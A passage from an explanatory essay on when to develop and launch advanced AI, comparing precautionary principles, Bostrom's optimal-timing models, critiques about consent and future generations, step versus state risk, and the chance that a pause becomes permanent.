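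Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that the regulator adjusts as news comes in. The regulator sets the cap to match how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge. They prove that, within the limits of the model, no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. If the firm goes as fast as the cap allows, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. If the firm goes slower, it has learned something worrying enough to hold back even a risk-loving firm, and society benefits from its restraint. For a technology with a finite number of possible scales, they also prove that this is the only rule with an equally good worst case that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

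The proof is a good argument for limiting speed rather than, say, taxing it. It gives no figure for the limit, which could be close to zero or too high to affect anyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's September halt. A good outcome is also only limited evidence that the risk was worth taking, since a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster turns out well nine times in ten.

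### Precautionary principles

Lawyers and regulators have their own approach to uncertain risks, the precautionary principle, whose versions vary widely in strength. Gollier and colleagues (2001), in *Precautionary principle*, give the weak version, in which a lack of full scientific knowledge is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a risk. For AI, this means a developer cannot skip a cost-effective safety test merely because nobody has proved the danger. Few people object to this version, but it doesn't settle how much caution is right.

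Strong versions of the precautionary principle, as Stewart describes them in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, require regulators to prohibit or control any activity that poses an uncertain risk of possibly significant environmental harm. The 2023 letter came close to this for AI, since its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The opposite approach is "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. Under it, governments would enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards.

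The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Almost every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some uncertain risk of serious harm. A regulator who applied a strong version consistently would have to ban a new drug because it might kill patients, and would also have to ban withholding it because patients might die without it. A strong version would likewise rule out both launching an advanced AI, which might kill everyone, and delaying it, which might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

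A common reply is to restrict the precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms, and Sunstein himself has defended such versions. Under one version, when some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can give reliable probabilities, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) adds the condition that people care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.

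The restricted principle can be stricter than option value. If the test in the launch example reveals nothing, expected value favours launching. But the worst outcome of launching is zero and the worst outcome of never launching is 60, so a person who followed the restricted principle would never launch. It is doubtful that the principle applies to AI. Many people care a great deal about the difference between 60 and 100, especially if it includes cures for their own illnesses, so Gardiner's condition may fail. And if a long delay could also end in catastrophe, through a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, both options have a catastrophic worst case and Sunstein's objection applies again.

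The argument from option value is stronger here because it compares the harms on both sides and doesn't rule anything out in advance. Stewart calls the strong principle unsound but still wants regulators to consider the value of learning more before allowing a risky activity. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also warn that interest groups can exploit scientific uncertainty and that governments can use precaution to disguise protectionism. A company that asked for a pause on its rivals' models might deserve suspicion for the same reason.

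### The long reflection

People may also be mistaken about what is worth wanting, and some choices could make such a mistake permanent. Ord, in *The Precipice*, and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long period, the "long reflection", working out what kind of future would be best. Until they had made enough progress, people would avoid irreversible steps, such as radically altering human nature or settling distant star systems under one set of values.

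The case rests partly on past moral errors. For much of history, many societies accepted slavery as normal. If one of them had been able to impose its values on everyone forever, it would have made that error permanent, probably without suspecting it was wrong. People today may also be making moral errors they can't see. Waiting has option value if later generations are likely to understand moral questions better, but it has little if moral opinion changes without improving.

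In Ord's scheme, the long reflection comes after humanity has reached safety, and advanced AI might help humanity get there. So the proposal doesn't automatically support delaying AI. It does if launching a system would settle the future, for example because a superintelligence would permanently enforce whatever goals its developers gave it. A developer who could build a system that people could correct, or that left big questions open, would address much of the concern without a long delay.

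The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government, strong enough to stop anyone anywhere from taking an irreversible step. Such a government might suppress the disagreement that reflection depends on, and might refuse to give up its power at the end. MacAskill concedes that people would have to lock in some rules and institutions to keep everything else open. Competition makes the problem worse. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that developers racing one another become less willing to delay even to install and test methods of control, which takes far less time than settling moral philosophy.

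### When waiting is irreversible

Waiting also closes off options. The OECD notes that the costs of a protective policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. A year of waiting usually gives up much less than a failed launch would, and option-value calculations account for that difference. But they also assume that the delay will end when the evidence justifies ending it.

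A pause might become permanent because the agency running it never accepts any evidence as good enough. In the launch example, with a perfect test, waiting is still better than launching today as long as the chance of a permanent pause is below about 34%. With a test that catches only half of flawed systems, the limit falls to 18%.

These limits depend heavily on valuing a world without advanced AI at 60 units. If never building advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe, the figure might be 10. Even with a perfect test, waiting is then worth only 80.4, barely above the 80 from launching today. A 1% chance that the pause never ends is enough to make launching today better. The argument from option value is therefore strongest for people who think life without advanced AI would be fairly good, or that a flawed system could eventually be replaced by a sound one.

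## The case for speed from the lives of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, most of them from illness and the effects of ageing. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many, though not all, of the people who die during each year of delay would have lived had it been launched sooner.

Bostrom accepted in 2003 that people who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he works out how much they should hurry. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that may kill them, but who will die fairly soon without it. He rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds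 superintelligence by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

Bostrom assumes the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis. In the forum discussion of the paper, he says he would not argue that the view is correct, but he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible mixed view.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues for speed with fewer reservations. He thinks policy should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and that a pause would gravely harm them by delaying medical progress. He also objects to the longtermist calculation. If 10²³ possible people each count for a significant amount, everyone alive today hardly matters by comparison, and Barnett finds any morality that implies this ghastly. He would reject such a morality even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does, but he admits that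 his case for speed depends in large part on the risk being low.

Barnett compares a government that blocks AI research to someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. One critic replied that a factory whose fumes give people cancer has harmed them, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not. If a pause is more like the retirement, it fails to prevent deaths, while a failed AI launch causes them. The distinction matters a great deal to people who think killing is worse than letting die, but not in Bostrom's models, which count only how long people live and how good their lives are.

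### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average if nobody launches. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

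(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom has told critics that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on this basis. The model shows only that average life expectancy rises. It doesn't account for how the extra years are distributed, and it counts a person's thousandth year as much as their next one. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus to make the bet favourable. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, which could be far better than launching now or never.

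The limit falls quickly if the medical benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33% for it to raise life expectancy overall.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom's second model lets the developer choose a date. It uses these quantities:

- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).
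- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- *t* is the number of years until the launch.

Writing exp(*x*) for e to the power *x*, the risk at the time of launch is *p*₀ exp(−*rt*), and the average number of years a person has left is

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)] / *m*₁.

The first part is the time people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the life expectancy afterwards, 1/*m*₁. At the best date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers the total, so the derivative of *E*(*t*) is zero. This gives

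*m*₁ − *m*₀ + *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) exp(−*rt*) = 0,

and solving for *t* gives the best wait:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the developer should launch immediately.

In the opening example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so *p*₀ = 0.2 and *r* = 0.105. Bostrom's death rates are *m*₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 = 0.0007. The expression in brackets comes to 1.07, its logarithm is 0.071, and the best wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. With a billion-year future at stake, the best wait for the same developer would be 160 years.

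The wait is so short because its benefits and harms are almost equal from the start. Waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance of such a life by two percentage points.

The formula also implies a fixed level of risk at which to launch, (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), which is 18.6% with these numbers. A developer whose system started at 50% risk would wait nine years and one whose system started at 80% would wait almost 14, but both would launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

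Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little and the developer should launch at once. If it falls by 50% a year, the best wait is about two and a half years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 15 months, because most of the safety work is done early.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

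Bostrom then adds considerations that the basic model leaves out. The table shows their effect for a system whose risk falls by a tenth each year. The figures are his published results where available, and the rest are calculated from his formulas.

| What the calculation includes | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
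| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount, life ten times as good after launch | None | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, medium risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, high risk aversion | 1.9 years | 9.0 years |

Discounting future years favors a longer wait when only the length of life matters. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, while 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, rather than 35 times as much, so they have more reason to protect what they have.

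A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect, because people spend each year of waiting living a worse life than they would after it. But if the starting risk in this example were above 34%, the developer should still wait for it to fall, however good life would become.

Risk aversion here means that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many. It lengthens the wait modestly. Bostrom takes his estimates of risk aversion from health economists who have studied how people value longer lives. He had to apply these estimates, which are based on ordinary human lifespans, to lives of many centuries, and it is hard to know whether people would have the same attitude to a gamble that could kill everyone they know.

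### Hurrying first and pausing later

The basic model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks progress is likely to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch. Researchers can then study the system itself instead of only its weaker predecessors, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. In his illustrative figures, the risk falls at 70% a year for some weeks or months after that point, at 25% a year for about another year, at 5% or 10% a year for several more, and at 2% a year from then on.

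With these figures, the best pause between having the system and launching it usually lasts from a few months to a few years. If the developer can also choose how quickly to build the system, sooner is often best. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Building the system sooner helps because safety research achieves more once it exists.

He also considers a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The developer launches earlier after a series of passes and later after a series of failures. The best policy still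 usually leads to a launch within a year or two, unless the system starts out very dangerous.

The advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launch depends on safety research speeding up at the right moment. That is plausible, but the rates of research progress are assumptions. If the most important safety work takes many years no matter how good the available system is, hurrying leaves researchers less time to do it. The developer must also be able to stop before launching. Bostrom himself puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, lists many ways in which a pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

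### Priority for the worst-off

Many people's risk of dying is far from the average. For someone with a 6% chance of dying each year, as many people in their eighties have, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's formula unless the risk from launching is above 36%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so waiting a year adds almost no risk of death for them, though it does postpone a better life.

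Many philosophers and economists believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. He argues that people in poor countries also have less time to wait, because their life expectancy is so much lower that they have fewer years left on average despite being younger.

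Bostrom considers an opposing view he calls the "full cup", on which it is a misfortune to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have by far the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best wait before launching would be significantly longer. He rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might remedy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

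That study is good evidence that many old people value the life they have left, but it does not show that they want to live for centuries or would risk their grandchildren's lives for the chance. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out.

Prioritarianism also supports speed less reliably than he suggests. Giving priority to the worst-off favours speed if "worst-off" means the people with the poorest prospects before the launch, but caution if it means the people whose lives turn out worst. A five-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had far less life than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay.

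### How fast people actually die

The eight-month result depends heavily on the death rate during the wait. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year because that gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years.

A constant annual death rate of 0.75% is unrealistic too, since it would give people an average of 133 more years. The death rate among people alive today is low at first and rises as they age. A more realistic version starts at 0.75% and increases the rate by 3.8% of its current value each year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The best wait is then a little over eight years.

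| Death rate before launch | Average years left without AI | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | 40 | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Starts at 0.75% and rises with age | 40 | 8.4 years | 8% |
| Constant 0.75% | 133 | 11.4 years | 6% |

The second and third rows are new calculations and do not come from Bostrom's paper. Häggström and the forum critics discussed below object to other parts of his argument.

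The choice between launching now and launching next year depends on how many people will die next year, so the best wait can grow twelvefold even if the 40-year average stays the same. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, which moves deaths that will mostly happen decades from now into the next few years and makes waiting look much more harmful than it is.

The correction matters less if life after the launch would also be much better. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, using the realistic death rate lengthens the best wait from zero to a little over two years. So the person-affecting view still favours a much earlier launch than the longtermist calculation. But if only length of life matters, the person-affecting view favours waiting most of a decade, during which about 7% of people now alive, or close to 600 million, would die.

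### Whether AI would deliver the medicine

Some forum critics call the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Raising it makes little difference. With Bostrom's original death rate, even a lifespan of a million years would shorten the best wait in the opening example only from eight months to about five. Lowering the figure can matter a lot, since the best wait would be almost 11 years if a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life.

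A small chance of very long lives supports speed almost as strongly as certainty would. Suppose a safe launch has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they already had. The best time to wait before launching is still less than three years. The result is the same if the treatment certainly works but only one person in ten, chosen at random, receives it. Ordinary doubt about the medical promise is therefore not enough to overturn the case for speed. The longtermist argument is robust for the same reason, so anyone who distrusts that reasoning has equal reason to be wary here.

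Medicine might also advance without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would considerably change the best time to launch. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people now alive could still expect to be alive then. One forum critic complains that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

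Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Another critic worries that powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that fate is worse than death and more safety research would make it less likely, the developer should wait longer. In favor of speed, he argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of losing control.

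### Consent and the wish that humanity continue

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of leaving out what people want. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not say 20% or even 1%, and would think the question absurd. He objects that overriding their wishes for the sake of their own life expectancy would be paternalistic. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

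Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly objects that in the surgery comparison a planner appears to decide when to operate and the patient has no say. Bostrom answers that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not address who may act on it. A launch imposes the risks on everyone, including people who would have refused them. Some of those with the power to launch may also have more to gain than others, which makes the problem worse. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

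Advocates of delay also face a problem of consent, because the patients who would die during a long pause have not agreed to it. Under Häggström's proposal, not launching is the default and needs no vote. That is easiest to defend if one thinks imposing a risk of death is worse than withholding a possible cure.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores people's concern for future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gives the example of everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. He expects that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet in Bostrom's models it would be no loss. Bostrom replies that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations, so their behavior is closer to the person-affecting view than to the longtermist one. Habryka grants that people care less about future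 generations but denies that they are indifferent to extinction.

Another participant in the same discussion cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Neither is strong evidence that people are indifferent to humanity's survival. A couple who have one child instead of three may still want humanity to survive, and people can think extinction would be very bad without thinking it uniquely bad.

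Even a mild wish for humanity to continue can justify a longer wait, because the best launch date in Bostrom's model is only slightly better than much later ones. In the opening example, with his original death rates, life expectancy is 1,120 years if the developer launches at once, 1,121 after the best wait of eight months, and 1,094 after five years. Waiting five years lowers life expectancy by about 2%, while the risk of extinction falls from 18.6% to 11.8%. A commenter who reprogrammed the model for the discussion of Bostrom's paper found that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. They could still expect to live more than 1,000 years. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

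## The case that long delay also endangers the future

Someone can accept everything longtermists say about the value of the future and still oppose a long delay. While humanity waits, it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might remove. Bostrom writes that a world that gives up superintelligence still faces some existential risk, and he expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. If he is right, extreme caution could reduce humanity's chance of the long future it is meant to protect.

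### Risk per step and risk per year

A step risk is the one-off risk of moving to a more powerful technology. A state risk grows with each year spent in a dangerous condition. A climber who crosses a crevasse on a snow bridge takes a step risk, which she may lower by spending an hour testing the snow. But if she is under an unstable slope while testing, she also runs a state risk that grows with every minute.

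The background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from everything except the AI step. If it is *b*, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over 50 years, and 1% a year to about 39%.

The table adds these two rates to the opening example, in which the risk from launching AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. It assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk.

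| Wait before launch | AI risk at launch | Total risk, 0.1% background | Total risk, 1% background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years | 7% | 8% | 16% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
| 160 years | Almost zero | 15% | 80% |

Waiting 160 years was best for a billion-year future when nothing else could go wrong. With a background risk of 0.1%, that wait is three times as dangerous as waiting 50 years. With a background risk of 1%, even waiting 50 years is twice as dangerous as launching immediately.

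These figures overstate the benefit of speed if superintelligence would remove only some of the other dangers. The rest would continue whether the launch came early or late, so launching early would help less.

### Growth as a way out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turn the objection into an economic model of technology as a whole. They assume that the hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative risk *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving is e to the power −*X*.

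They then add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by date. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology improves. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk from it.

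Suppose humanity needs 100 years to get through a dangerous period of technological development, with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of survival is about 61%. At twice the speed, the period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78%. If humanity stops partway through permanently, the risk keeps accumulating and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

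Faster growth can make the next few decades more dangerous and still improve humanity's odds overall, if it brings forward a riskier stage that humanity would have reached anyway. In January 2025 conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual positions in the AI debate, where people who care about the far future tend to want more delay.

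So far the argument gives no reason to expect that the danger will ever fall. If it never does, catastrophe is eventually certain whether progress is fast or slow.

### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are optimistic because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. People who already have plenty gain less from extra consumption, and they value survival more because they have better lives to lose. In some places, pollution rose with early industrial growth and fell once people could afford clean air. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose a similar "existential risk Kuznets curve".

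In the model, technology *A* sets the most a society could consume. The society actually consumes a share *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by forgoing dangerous methods of production. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is greater than zero, and β is greater than both α and 1. With *x* fixed, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But because β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption steady and put every gain from new technology into safety would become safer.

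A planner who discounts the future chooses *x* to get the most well-being over time. At first the planner gives up nothing and the danger rises. Later the sacrifices grow quickly enough for the danger to fall. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if each doubling of consumption adds less well-being than the one before, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the realistic case.

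They illustrate this with an economy that grows by 2% a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. In this example, the danger peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for skipping a decade of danger, whereas in the opening example the first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by two percentage points. The two models measure different things and neither set of numbers comes from observation, but the comparison suggests that faster growth in general cannot justify taking a large AI risk much sooner.

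The model's conclusion also depends on someone choosing safety spending well. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of earlier work on the same idea, a commenter objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other researchers consider present policy far from optimal, but argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of wealth. An AI race may fit that description fairly well.

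The main result also may not apply to speeding up AI alone, because it covers only an acceleration in which everything that affects the danger moves forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools and policies improve at a pace that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can then turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one and reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could be such a case if safety research needs a certain number of years and AI capability keeps advancing in the meantime.

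### When the advance itself is dangerous

The argument for speed changes if the danger comes from developing new technology and disappears when development stops. Each advance is then like an experiment that might destroy the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard rate depend on *Ȧ*, the speed of technological development, raised to a power ζ (zeta). The value of ζ determines how the danger responds to speed.

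When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, so the total doubles. When ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If this is the only kind of risk, the safest course is to stop altogether, because humanity would then never run the remaining experiments.

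With good safety policy, moving faster is safer in more cases. In the model, one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once, as when a city monitors its wastewater for new diseases and catches a leak from any laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that much safety work can't be shared this way. Every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, for example, so running the experiments together doesn't reduce the amount needed.

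In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate can also be finite, because faster growth reduces state risk but may increase the risk from the advance itself.

The safest growth rate is positive, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, but it can be much slower than a society's current rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous transition takes *N* years, the state risk is 0.1% a year, ζ is 2, and the cumulative risk is 0.001*N* + 2/*N*. Completing the transition in ten years gives an 81% chance of survival, and so does taking 200 years. Taking about 45 years is safest, with a 91% chance. In this example, a society on course to finish in ten years should slow down by more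 than a factor of four.

2PM draws the much stronger conclusion that caution should lie in steering and reinforcement, "not in braking". That would follow only if growth were already at or below the safest rate. We can know that the safest rate is above zero without knowing whether the present pace of AI is above or below it.

### Which kind of risk AI poses

Bostrom classed the creation of superintelligence as a step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) does the same. On this view, the cumulative risk rises sharply around the launch and then levels off, because either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent later ones. This view fits the fear that developers will lose control of a system when they launch it.

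Other dangers from AI look more like state risks. If thousands of people can use AI to design a pathogen, the chance that one of them does so accumulates over the years. And if companies hand over control to AI gradually instead of in a single launch, the many small steps are hard to distinguish from a dangerous state.

In a 2024 paper on AI and growth, Charles Jones studies a society deciding how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a fixed extinction risk each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as a risk from the advance itself, even though a yearly risk sounds like a state risk. They reason that the danger comes with each gain in technology and ends when society stops making such gains.

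The Faster, please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* uses their paper to argue against slowing AI down. It compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, it argues, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. This holds if the danger grows with the time spent at each step. If the danger comes from moving to the next step, going faster removes none of it and leaves less time to check whether that step is safe.

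Most calls for extreme caution stem from a fear of losing control of AI, which seems closer to a step risk. If so, the models above give little support for haste, particularly if time spent on research makes the next step safer. The case for haste then has to rest mainly on the other dangers that AI would remove.

### Never building it

A civilisation that never builds advanced AI might survive and still lose most of its potential. Curing every disease, protecting the whole planet from disaster and settling other star systems may be too difficult for humans without AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, a ban on AI that kept humanity on Earth would leave the world with one ten-billionth of the lives it might have had, which on the total view is hardly better than extinction.

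The weak point of the stagnation argument is the claim that humanity could never manage these things without advanced AI. People went from the first powered flight to the Moon in 66 years, and a million years leaves far more time for slow progress. The argument also requires a ban to hold for all that time, although every generation could repeal it. It is more convincing when combined with background risk. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average, so it might not survive long enough to achieve these things slowly.

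Anyone who thinks never building AI is as bad as extinction should count the chance that a pause becomes permanent as part of the risk of pausing. Suppose a ten-year pause cuts the AI risk from 20% to 7%, and there is no background risk. The pause then improves the odds of a good future only if the chance that it never ends is below about 14%.

### How a pause could become permanent

A ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A legislature could pass a one-year ban and renew it every year, each time for a sensible reason. If each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, the ban has about an 8% chance of lasting through 50 renewals. If each has a 99% chance, the ban's chance of lasting that long rises to about 60%.

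The longtermist calculation could itself encourage officials to keep extending a delay. An official who expects the future to last a billion years would see almost no loss in waiting another year, so almost any hope of further safety progress would justify an extension. The same reasoning would apply the next year. If the official overestimates what each extra year will achieve, the delays could continue long after research has stopped making AI safer.

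A pause that ends when a system passes its safety tests avoids this problem only if people act on the results. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to do so. Officials may hesitate to approve even a safe system, because they would bear terrible responsibility for a disastrous launch but might never learn that a system they rejected was safe. The companies and researchers who would have pressed for an end to the pause may also have moved on to other work.

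### The nuclear power comparison

Japan's nuclear shutdown shows how long a halt for safety can last. The country had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and all the surviving ones were offline within about 14 months. By the end of 2024, utilities had restarted 14 and retired more than 20, including the ten at the two Fukushima plants.

Avoiding nuclear power is also a common example of caution that kills people, because countries that avoid it often burn more coal and gas. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from coal plants in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly a year's electricity for 150,000 Europeans. Their figure for nuclear power was about 0.05. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had saved about 1.8 million lives between 1971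 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

Researchers dispute these numbers. Markandya and Wilkinson's range for coal is about 6 to 98 deaths per terawatt-hour. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that Kharecha and Hansen should have compared nuclear power with renewable energy and efficiency, not only with fossil fuels. Estimates of deaths from nuclear accidents also vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to the accident. A 2006 report commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament projected 30,000 to 60,000 across a much larger population. Even 60,000 is far below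 Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of 1.8 million deaths prevented by nuclear power, although their estimate depends heavily on what people would have burned instead.

The comparison is good evidence that fear of a rare disaster can lead people to accept more deaths from ordinary causes. It is much weaker evidence about existential risk, because a reactor accident leaves survivors who can improve the next reactor, and coal smoke has never threatened human survival. The comparison also depends on nuclear power replacing something harmful. A commenter on the forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes this point by contrasting nuclear power with AI art, which replaces no comparable danger. AI that cured diseases or prevented pandemics would be a better match.

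### The reply that a finite delay is affordable

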